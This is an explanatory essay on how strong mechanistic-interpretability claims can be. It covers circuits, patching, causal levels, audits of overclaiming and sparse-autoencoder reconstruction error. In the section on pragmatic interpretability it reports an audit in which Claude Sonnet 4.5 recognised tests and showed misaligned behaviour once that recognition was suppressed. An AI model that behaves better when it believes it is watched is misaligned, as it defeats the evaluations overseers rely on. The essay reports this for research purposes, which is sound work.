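# How strong a claim about a neural network's internal mechanism can be when reconstruction is imperfect and methods disagree

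## What a mechanistic claim is and why it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains neural networks' behaviour by examining their internal parts. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but not the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers have to work that method out afterwards. They express their results as mechanistic claims, which are statements that certain internal parts of a network interact in a certain way to produce a behaviour.

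The concept of a mechanism comes from the philosophy of science. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines it as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. In a heart, the entities are the chambers and valves, the activities are contracting and closing, and the organisation is the order in which these happen. A neural network can in principle be described completely, because it is one enormous mathematical function, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that such a description would be useless for explaining what the network does in a particular context. A useful claim therefore leaves out most of the network, and much of the difficulty is in knowing whether the omissions matter.

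### How a transformer computes

Most current claims are about transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its output to.

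A standard layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much each position takes from the others. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the one the network predicts is most likely to come next.

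Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $L$ is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP added at each layer. Each term depends on the earlier ones, because every component computes its output from a stream that the components before it have already changed. Crediting a component with only its own term therefore leaves out its effect on later terms.

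### From neurons to features

The neuron looks like the natural unit for an explanation. Unfortunately many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. The leading account of why is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. (An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer or component produces for a given input.)

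Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer has room for one number but needs to record two concepts. It can store +1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because +1 and −1 cancel to 0, which already means "neither". If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand, so packing concepts together causes few errors as long as they are rare.

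Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues show why with an example in which two concepts are stored along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

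Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate the mixture. An SAE is a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining coefficient by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

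Training rewards a close match to the original activation and penalises using many coefficients. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature. A researcher may then label it with a concept, usually after reading the texts on which it is most active. The activation at the word "Paris" might decompose into a large amount of a "French cities" feature, a smaller amount of a "capitals" feature, and a remainder that no feature covers.

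An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so it can stand in for the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. The resulting replacement model is the original network with some components exchanged for more readable approximations. Findings from this model apply, in the first place, to the model itself rather than to the original network.

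### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. In a standard example, a passage contains the tokens A B C and later A B, and many models predict C. Barez and colleagues recount how Elhage and colleagues (2021) traced this behaviour in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. A "previous-token head" in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, an "induction head" in the second layer uses that information to attend to the position holding C and raises the logit for C. The circuit consists of the two heads and the link between them.

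Ablation tests such an account by replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and observing what changes. If the account is right, zeroing the output of the previous-token head should erase the trace of B and most of the network's preference for C. If the preference survived intact, that would be evidence against the account.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a second, carefully chosen input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher saves a component's activation from the Italy prompt and inserts it into a run on the France prompt. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment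 can't detect a component responsible for something the prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a city, because patching it would have no effect, however essential it was.

### The parts of an explanation, and how each can fail

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Their description step covers both what each component does and how the components interact, which are better kept separate. That gives four steps: dividing the network, labelling the pieces, saying how they interact, and testing the result. Any one of these can go wrong while the others look fine. Philosophers describe explanation in other sciences in much the same way. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) lists decomposition into parts and operations, localisation (matching operations to the parts that perform them), and recomposition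 of the whole.

The division into parts can be arbitrary. Sharkey and colleagues note that the inputs on which a direction is most active often suggest a plausible interpretation even when the direction was chosen at random, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the direction corresponds to a part of the network. SAE features can be arbitrary too. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, according to Barez and colleagues, although broader clusters of related features may be more stable. They also describe "absorption", in which a feature that appears to mean "starts with S" can stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the S.

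A label can be wrong even when the division is reasonable. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose work Sharkey and colleagues discuss, showed people the texts that most activated particular directions in BERT, an early language model. The meaning people reported changed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. A subtler error is to correctly label information that is present but that the network does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that models encode linguistic properties that their task never requires. A researcher can decode such a property from the activations with high accuracy and still be wrong to include it in the mechanism.

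Identifying and labelling a network's parts correctly does not establish how they are connected, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with a case from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region of motor cortex in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold duplicate copies, or each might depend on the other. Li and colleagues (2016) compared these possibilities by briefly silencing one side or both. When they silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The results favoured two partly redundant halves, either of which could restore the other. Recording from both halves without silencing either could not have distinguished the possibilities. The same problem arises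 when two attention heads both raise the logit of the right answer, since one may feed into the other or each may be able to raise it alone.

Intervention tests can also mislead, by understating or overstating what a component contributes. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input, so an important head may look dispensable. Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda (2024) for this "self-repair". An experiment on zebra finches shows the opposite error. Suddenly silencing one song region stops the bird singing, but the song returns after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its large effect overstates what the region itself contributes. Patching results can change with the choice of the second input and of the score that measures the effect. Intervention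 is still useful, but "we removed it and the behaviour changed" supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Sharkey and colleagues say that confusing hypotheses with conclusions has been common in the field.

### The same output by different steps

An explanation can match a network's outputs and still be wrong about its mechanism, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Sorting is an example. Selection sort finds the smallest item in a list, swaps it to the front, and repeats on what remains. Merge sort sorts small pieces and then combines them. *Neural Execution Engines* (2020) describes the combining step: the program keeps a pointer into each of two sorted lists, takes the smaller of the two numbers they point to, and advances only the pointer to that number.

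Given the list 3 4 2 1, selection sort and merge sort both return 1 2 3 4. After its first pass, selection sort holds 1 4 2 3, while merge sort, having sorted each pair, holds 3 4 1 2. If we swap the last two numbers at that point, selection sort still finishes correctly because it has yet to sort them. Merge sort returns 2 1 3 4, because its final merge works only if each half is already in order. Inputs and correct outputs alone could not distinguish the two programs, but this intervention does. Counting comparisons would also distinguish them, since on a thousand items selection sort makes 499,500 and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000.

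Learned programs vary in this way too. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020), three sets of permitted instructions all allow correct sorting but lead to algorithms whose running times grow as $n^3$, $n^2$ and $n \log n$ for a list of $n$ items.

Networks trained on the same task and examples can also work differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic by which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Some networks used a known method, the "Clock", which treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. Others used a different procedure, which the researchers named the "Pizza", and some ran several procedures in parallel. Small changes to the training settings or starting parameters could change which procedures a network learned. A researcher who had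 correctly explained one of these networks could therefore have been wrong to assume that another worked the same way because it gave the same answers.

The same doubt applies to an approximation that researchers build to explain a network. For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can add correction terms that make their replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. They warn that even an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. The two models may still behave differently when perturbed, as the two sorting programs did.

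### Three limits on the strength of a claim

Reconstruction error is the difference between a true activation and the features' approximation of it. Small errors in one layer can compound in the next. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement for an 18-layer model without correcting these errors, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only half of a varied set of test prompts.

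Unexplained computation is broader. It includes anything that helps produce the output but is missing from the explanation, whether or not it shows up in an error score. The same researchers traced how a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" and found that the word "National" had almost no influence in their diagram. They suggest this is probably because the word acts mainly on attention patterns, which their method takes as given and does not explain.

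Finally, competent researchers can study the same behaviour and arrive at different mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task that generalises modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), Stander and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2024) each interpreted such networks differently.

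## State what the claim says and what evidence it would need

Researchers can't tell whether two explanations of a network contradict each other until they know what each one claims, and the wording often leaves this unclear. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that papers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, measured with different experiments, which makes their results hard to compare.

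Take the sentence "this circuit computes refusal", written about a chatbot that declines harmful requests. A reader could understand any of these claims:

- The circuit's activations reveal whether the chatbot will refuse.
- Changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- On a particular prompt, it refused because of what the circuit did.
- No other part of the network produces refusal.
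- All of this holds for any prompt.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. If a researcher has tested only whether the activations predict refusal, writing "computes" can lead readers to believe every claim on the list.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Association concerns whether A and B vary together. Intervention concerns whether changing A changes B. Counterfactuals concern whether B would have been different in a single past case if A had been different. Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example.

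At the level of association, the researcher runs many prompts, records whether the model refused ($y=1$) or complied ($y=0$), and saves the activation $h$ at some layer. If the activation helps to predict refusal, then

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on saved activations. A successful probe supports the statement "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal", because the network may not use the information the probe decodes. The activation and the refusal may instead both depend on another concept that an earlier layer encodes. Probes can also learn patterns that depend little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), cited by Joshi and colleagues, showed that probes could fit labels assigned at random.

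At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

Pearl's "do" marks a value that the experimenter set, rather than one that occurred on its own. If setting a value in one part of the network changes the refusal rate, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the part is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse).

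Caution is needed because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same change, and because an edit can open a route the network does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the second problem from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be reproduced with two numbers. Suppose the activation is $(a, b)$. The first number tracks the concept, but no later component reads it. The second is always zero in normal use, but changing it would change the output. On one prompt the activation is $(-1, 0)$ and on another it is $(1, 0)$. A researcher patches the first activation with the second, but only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, which correlates with the concept because $a$ does. The first activation becomes $(0, 1)$, and the output changes because $b$ is now 1. Neither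 number influenced the original answer, but the researcher could mistake this result for evidence of how the network uses the concept.

For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence that a feature has a role in a mechanism. Their standard for stronger evidence includes controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways.

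When a jailbreak succeeds on a particular prompt, we can ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. A good answer to this counterfactual question supports only the claim that the model would have refused on that run with that change. Extending the claim to other prompts takes further evidence or assumptions.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning a prompt with a changed activation can give a different output for reasons unrelated to the change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses this by keeping the randomness of the original run. Its method relies on the fact that sampling a word in the ordinary way gives the same probabilities as adding a random number from a particular distribution to each word's logit and choosing the word with the highest total.

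Suppose the first word will be either "Sorry", with a logit of 1.0, or "Sure", with a logit of 0.6. Sampling adds random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9, so the totals are 1.2 and 1.5 and the model begins with "Sure". Now suppose an edit raises the logit of "Sorry" to 2.0. With the same random numbers, the totals would have been 2.2 and 1.5, and the model would have refused. With fresh random numbers of −0.3 and 1.8, the totals would be 1.7 and 2.4, and the model would comply despite the edit. Repeated fresh runs measure how often the edited model refuses, which is an interventional quantity, but they don't show what would have happened on the original occasion.

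Pearl's general procedure has the same three steps: infer the unobserved factors behind what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step. This seems too strict for a model that always picks the highest-scoring word, because such a model has no randomness to recover, and rerunning the prompt with the edit shows what that exact edit would have done. It is still uncertain whether the edit amounts to "the refusal feature had been active" or also disturbed something else. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide in transformers.

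### A head that passes three tests and fails a fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. On one task, adding and subtracting clock times, ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts the probability to about 15% of its original value. The same ablation lowered the log-probability by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. A classifier could also identify the kind of task in the prompt from the selected heads.

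The most important of the five heads also passed a repair test, in which restoring its original activation over the prompt undid 82% of the damage. This doesn't establish that the head selects the operation, though many researchers would say it does. If the head did select the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. That move raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt by 1.209, but when Quirke took the activation from another subtraction prompt, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The head was carrying over something general about the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

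Without that control, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a success. But Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and many of those effects lack confidence intervals. A portable "add" signal could also exist in parts of the network that Quirke did not test.

### Estimands, intervention classes and equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to commit to three things that the phrase "this circuit computes refusal" leaves vague.

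An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The question "What does this head do?" has no estimand, but "How much does the refusal rate change, averaged over direct requests for weapon instructions, when we replace this head's output with its average?" does. An experiment on 500 prompts gives an estimate of that change. The accuracy of a probe on the same head estimates a different quantity, even if the two results sound similar in an abstract.

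The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim is about. Different forms of ablation may have different effects, so a researcher who has only zeroed a head's output has evidence only about zeroing.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. If ablating a head lowers the refusal rate, the head may compute the decision to refuse, or it may pass on a decision computed in an earlier layer. These two hypotheses stay in the same class until someone runs an experiment for which they predict different results, such as testing whether the decision is already present and effective before the head.

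An answer is identifiable when it is the only one the evidence allows, but often several remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations that perfectly fitted the same tiny network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of reporting one chosen arbitrarily.

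This is also why the last two claims about refusal do not fit neatly on Pearl's three levels. "No other part produces refusal" means that the equivalence class has only one member, and no number of successful ablations of the same circuit can establish that. "This holds for any prompt" means that an effect measured on one set of inputs carries over to others. Causal inference has a separate theory, called transportability, of when that is justified.

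### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, chosen to cover the main interpretability methods. They rated each claim twice, once for what its method could establish and once for what its wording asserted, on three levels that rise from association to intervention to counterfactual. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording above the level of the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result described in terms such as "the circuit". The rest, 12.4% of all scored claims, were two levels too high, such as a probing result described as showing that the model "encodes" something. The average rate of claims worded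 too strongly was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in papers on applied work.

Reporting the figure to a decimal place overstates its precision. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the first round of coding under human oversight. Seven models then repeated the work from a fixed prompt, and their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and its figure fell to 42%. The models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers arranged checks against the original papers for only 43 claims, and they have not published the list of papers.

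The share also depends on the coding rules, which assign a cautious phrase such as "may encode" the same level as "encodes". It fell to 47% when the researchers excused gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as counterfactual in its codebook but as associational in the checklist at the end. An author who uses "encodes" to mean "is decodable from" has therefore overclaimed under the codebook but not under the checklist.

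The pilot is decent evidence that readers can't tell from a claim's verb which experiment was run, but it is poor evidence about how many findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues say much the same, and mention a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. That wording is too strong under their scheme, but several groups have independently replicated the paper's findings.

A second check concerns identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. One identification assumption of activation patching is that the patch does not activate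 a normally dormant route. This assumption fails in the two-number example above.

None of the ten papers had a section setting out its identification assumptions. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. No paper included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five papers treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, as evidence for the causal claim itself, and three did so in part. The other two, which were mainly written to criticise existing methods, kept the score and the claim separate.

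Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding criterion, borrowed from the conventions of econometrics, and a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders and again reported no dedicated sections. But those coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show what the main text contains. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The full reading of ten papers is more informative, and it mainly shows that influential work has left readers to reconstruct the assumptions themselves.

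### The objection that identification is too strict

Some researchers doubt that useful work needs a complete or unique explanation of a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues for judging methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would suggest progress towards the real goal. It credits the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". One example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was also good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

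Joshi and colleagues accept that this may be enough for exploration. But they say success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real task. They point to probes built on SAE features, which fail when the data change, and argue that identification theory makes such failures predictable. The DeepMind team, however, learned by trying SAE probes that they generalise poorly. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test their framework's predictions in advance, so its practical advantage over thorough testing is still unproven.

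The evidence required can also depend on how a finding will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying inputs requires much less exact identification than editing a single piece of knowledge, which requires isolating an individual element. Lin and Liu would require disclosure only from papers that make causal claims. A team that reports only that a direction helped it catch bad behaviour does not need to prove that the direction is the model's own concept of being tested.

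### What to write down before testing

A researcher can make the claim "this circuit computes refusal" testable by starting with a narrower one, such as "this attention head contributes to refusal of direct harmful requests". The entries below are invented, but each one sets in advance something the researcher could otherwise easily adjust after seeing the results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
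| Model version | One named release of the model, with its weights unchanged and no system prompt |
| Inputs | 500 direct harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, none of them used to find the head; no jailbreaks |
| Component | One named head, at the last token of the prompt |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output with its average over other harmless requests |
| Predicted effect | Refusal of harmful requests falls by at least 30 percentage points; answers to harmless requests stay as accurate as before |
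| Refuting result | Refusal falls by less than 10 points, or falls just as far when the researcher replaces other heads chosen at random from the same layer |

The prediction includes something that should not change, because removing a head that merely keeps the whole network working would also lower the refusal rate. Hu and colleagues recommend this, along with saying where and when the effect should appear. A fall of between 10 and 30 points would be inconclusive here, and it is better to decide that in advance.

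The result that would refute the claim needs the most thought, because self-repair means that a small effect doesn't necessarily show that the head does nothing. If the researcher intends to use that explanation, the plan should state which later components would have to change and by how much, since otherwise no result could refute the claim.

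## Measure how much of the activations is left unexplained

A claim that names SAE features is about an approximation of the network's activations, so anyone making or judging it needs to know how much the approximation leaves out. Researchers usually report the size of the error, the number of features the SAE used, and how much the error worsens the network's predictions.

### The standard scores

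The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error from a very crude guess:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the true activation, $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing $\bar h$ for every token. If the activations have an average squared distance of 50 from their mean, and the SAE's reconstructions have an average squared distance of 5 from the true activations, the FVU is 0.1. Papers often report this as "90% of variance explained".

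Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of features active on a token. An FVU is hard to interpret without it, because an SAE that can use more features at once will reconstruct activations more accurately. The size of the dictionary (the full set of features) matters too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by keeping a separate feature for every possible activation. Such an SAE would explain nothing, despite its excellent FVU and $L_0$.

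To measure the damage to predictions, researchers run the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation. They then measure the loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. "Loss recovered" puts the result on a scale where 0% is as bad as replacing the activation with zeros and 100% is as good as the original network:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

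Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original network, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction, and 12 with the activations set to zero. The loss recovered is 8.8/9, or 97.8%. The score is this high mostly because zeroing the activations makes the network do about as badly as guessing at random among 160,000 tokens. If the reference point were a milder ablation with a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 90%. Shi and colleagues note that some papers use zeros as the reference and others use the average activation, so their scores are not comparable.

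The rise of 0.2 in loss can also mean a large drop in capability, because loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If multiplying the compute by ten cuts the loss by 11%, training a model to a loss of 3.2 takes about 28% of the compute needed to reach 3.0.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute figure is easier to interpret, although calculating it requires knowing how loss fell with compute for similar models. Outsiders often don't know this, but anyone who can run the network can report the raw rise in loss.

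### One direction can dominate the score

FVU weights each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation because early MLP layers write extremely large values, called "massive activations", at a few token positions. These values help the network create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

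If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the dominant direction accounts for a share $w$ = 99.9% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs that direction perfectly but leaves 30% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total FVU is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, so the SAE explains 99.97% of the variance, even though the 0.1% outside the dominant direction could contain nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary sentence from another.

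Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost exactly this situation in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance and left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 12–33%. Four of the models show how misleading the total can be:

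| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total FVU | FVU outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss with the SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Among the four models, the SAEs for Qwen have by far the lowest total FVU and those for Gemma the highest. Outside the dominant direction, the Qwen SAEs have the highest FVU, and inserting one also raises the loss the most. But even FVU outside the dominant direction is not a substitute for measuring the loss. Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, has the lowest FVU outside that direction of any model tested, yet the second-largest rise in loss, at 0.176.

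These SAEs were small, with four features per activation dimension, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only five million tokens. Larger SAEs would probably leave less unexplained. In GPT-2, doubling the number of features reduced the FVU outside the dominant direction from 14.9% to 13.1%.

The distortion also varies a lot among SAEs released by other groups. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the FVU outside the dominant direction is typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. In Qwen Scope it is typically about 99 times higher, but this comparison is a little unfair because its developers left tokens with extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan removed such tokens (about 0.8% of the total) from the evaluation, the gap almost disappeared.

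Calculating the split for each SAE is therefore worthwhile, and it doesn't require retraining. Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler but unreliable precaution. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%.

Before training a new SAE, researchers can also remove the dominant direction, then add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the FVU outside the dominant direction from 33.0% to 21.8% and cut the rise in loss by 44%. In the other models it reduced the FVU by less than 5%, so most of the error in those models has some other cause.

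### What the error is made of

Some of the remaining error may persist however large the dictionary gets, so the simplest explanation, that the dictionary is too small, may be incomplete. Researchers can check this by training larger and larger SAEs and fitting a curve to the error. Gao and colleagues found that their curves fitted substantially better with a constant term, which represents the error that would persist.

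Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

The curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million. With 16 million it would be 0.20, and it never goes below its constant term, 0.186. If the constant were zero, a researcher could attribute all the unexplained variance to features that a bigger SAE would eventually find. A positive constant suggests that this kind of SAE can't explain some of the variance at any size. It doesn't prove this, because the constant comes from extending the curve beyond the largest SAE that anyone measured.

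Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain something like unstructured noise, which SAEs are very bad at compressing. At the rates they measured, doubling the dictionary would reduce reconstruction error by about 3% on purely random data and by about a sixth on GPT-2's activations.

For each SAE, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. They called the part it predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The map's $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. It is a little surprising that a linear map can predict any of the error, and this suggests that the SAEs were mostly missing whole groups of directions in the activations.

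They then compared SAEs of different sizes that all used about 60 features per token. As the dictionaries grew, linear error shrank, while nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance. This led them to divide the total into three parts:

- Absent features are the part of the error that disappears as the dictionary grows. The SAE has not learned these features yet, but a larger one would.
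- Linear error, in this narrower sense, is the predictable part that would remain even in a very large SAE.
- Nonlinear error is the part that the linear map cannot predict.

The SAE with 16,000 features has a total FVU of 0.31, and on the curve, absent features account for about 0.12 of that total. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of this SAE's error were about equal in size, so nonlinear error, the unpredictable part, would be roughly 0.16. That leaves about 0.03 for the linear error that persists.

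The division affects what to do next. A larger dictionary should help with absent features, but nonlinear error may require a different method or more features active at once. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

Leaving out the nonlinear error seems to hurt the network's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the network's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

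The evidence that the two parts differ in kind is weaker. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for nonlinear error and 54% for linear error, and the features from nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest. As the dictionary grew, nonlinear error stayed constant only in the middle layers. It fell somewhat in other layers, though the researchers had few SAEs to compare there. Shi and colleagues also point out that being able to predict part of the error doesn't mean that part consists of interpretable features.

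Some of the error depends on what text the SAE was trained on. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on medical questions and answers and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained up to 20% more variance on medical text, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. Some of this gain may have come from the fixed format of the training examples, many of which were exam questions, rather than from their medical content. Even so, a large linear error may still be reducible, since it can reflect a mismatch between the SAE's training text and the text under study.

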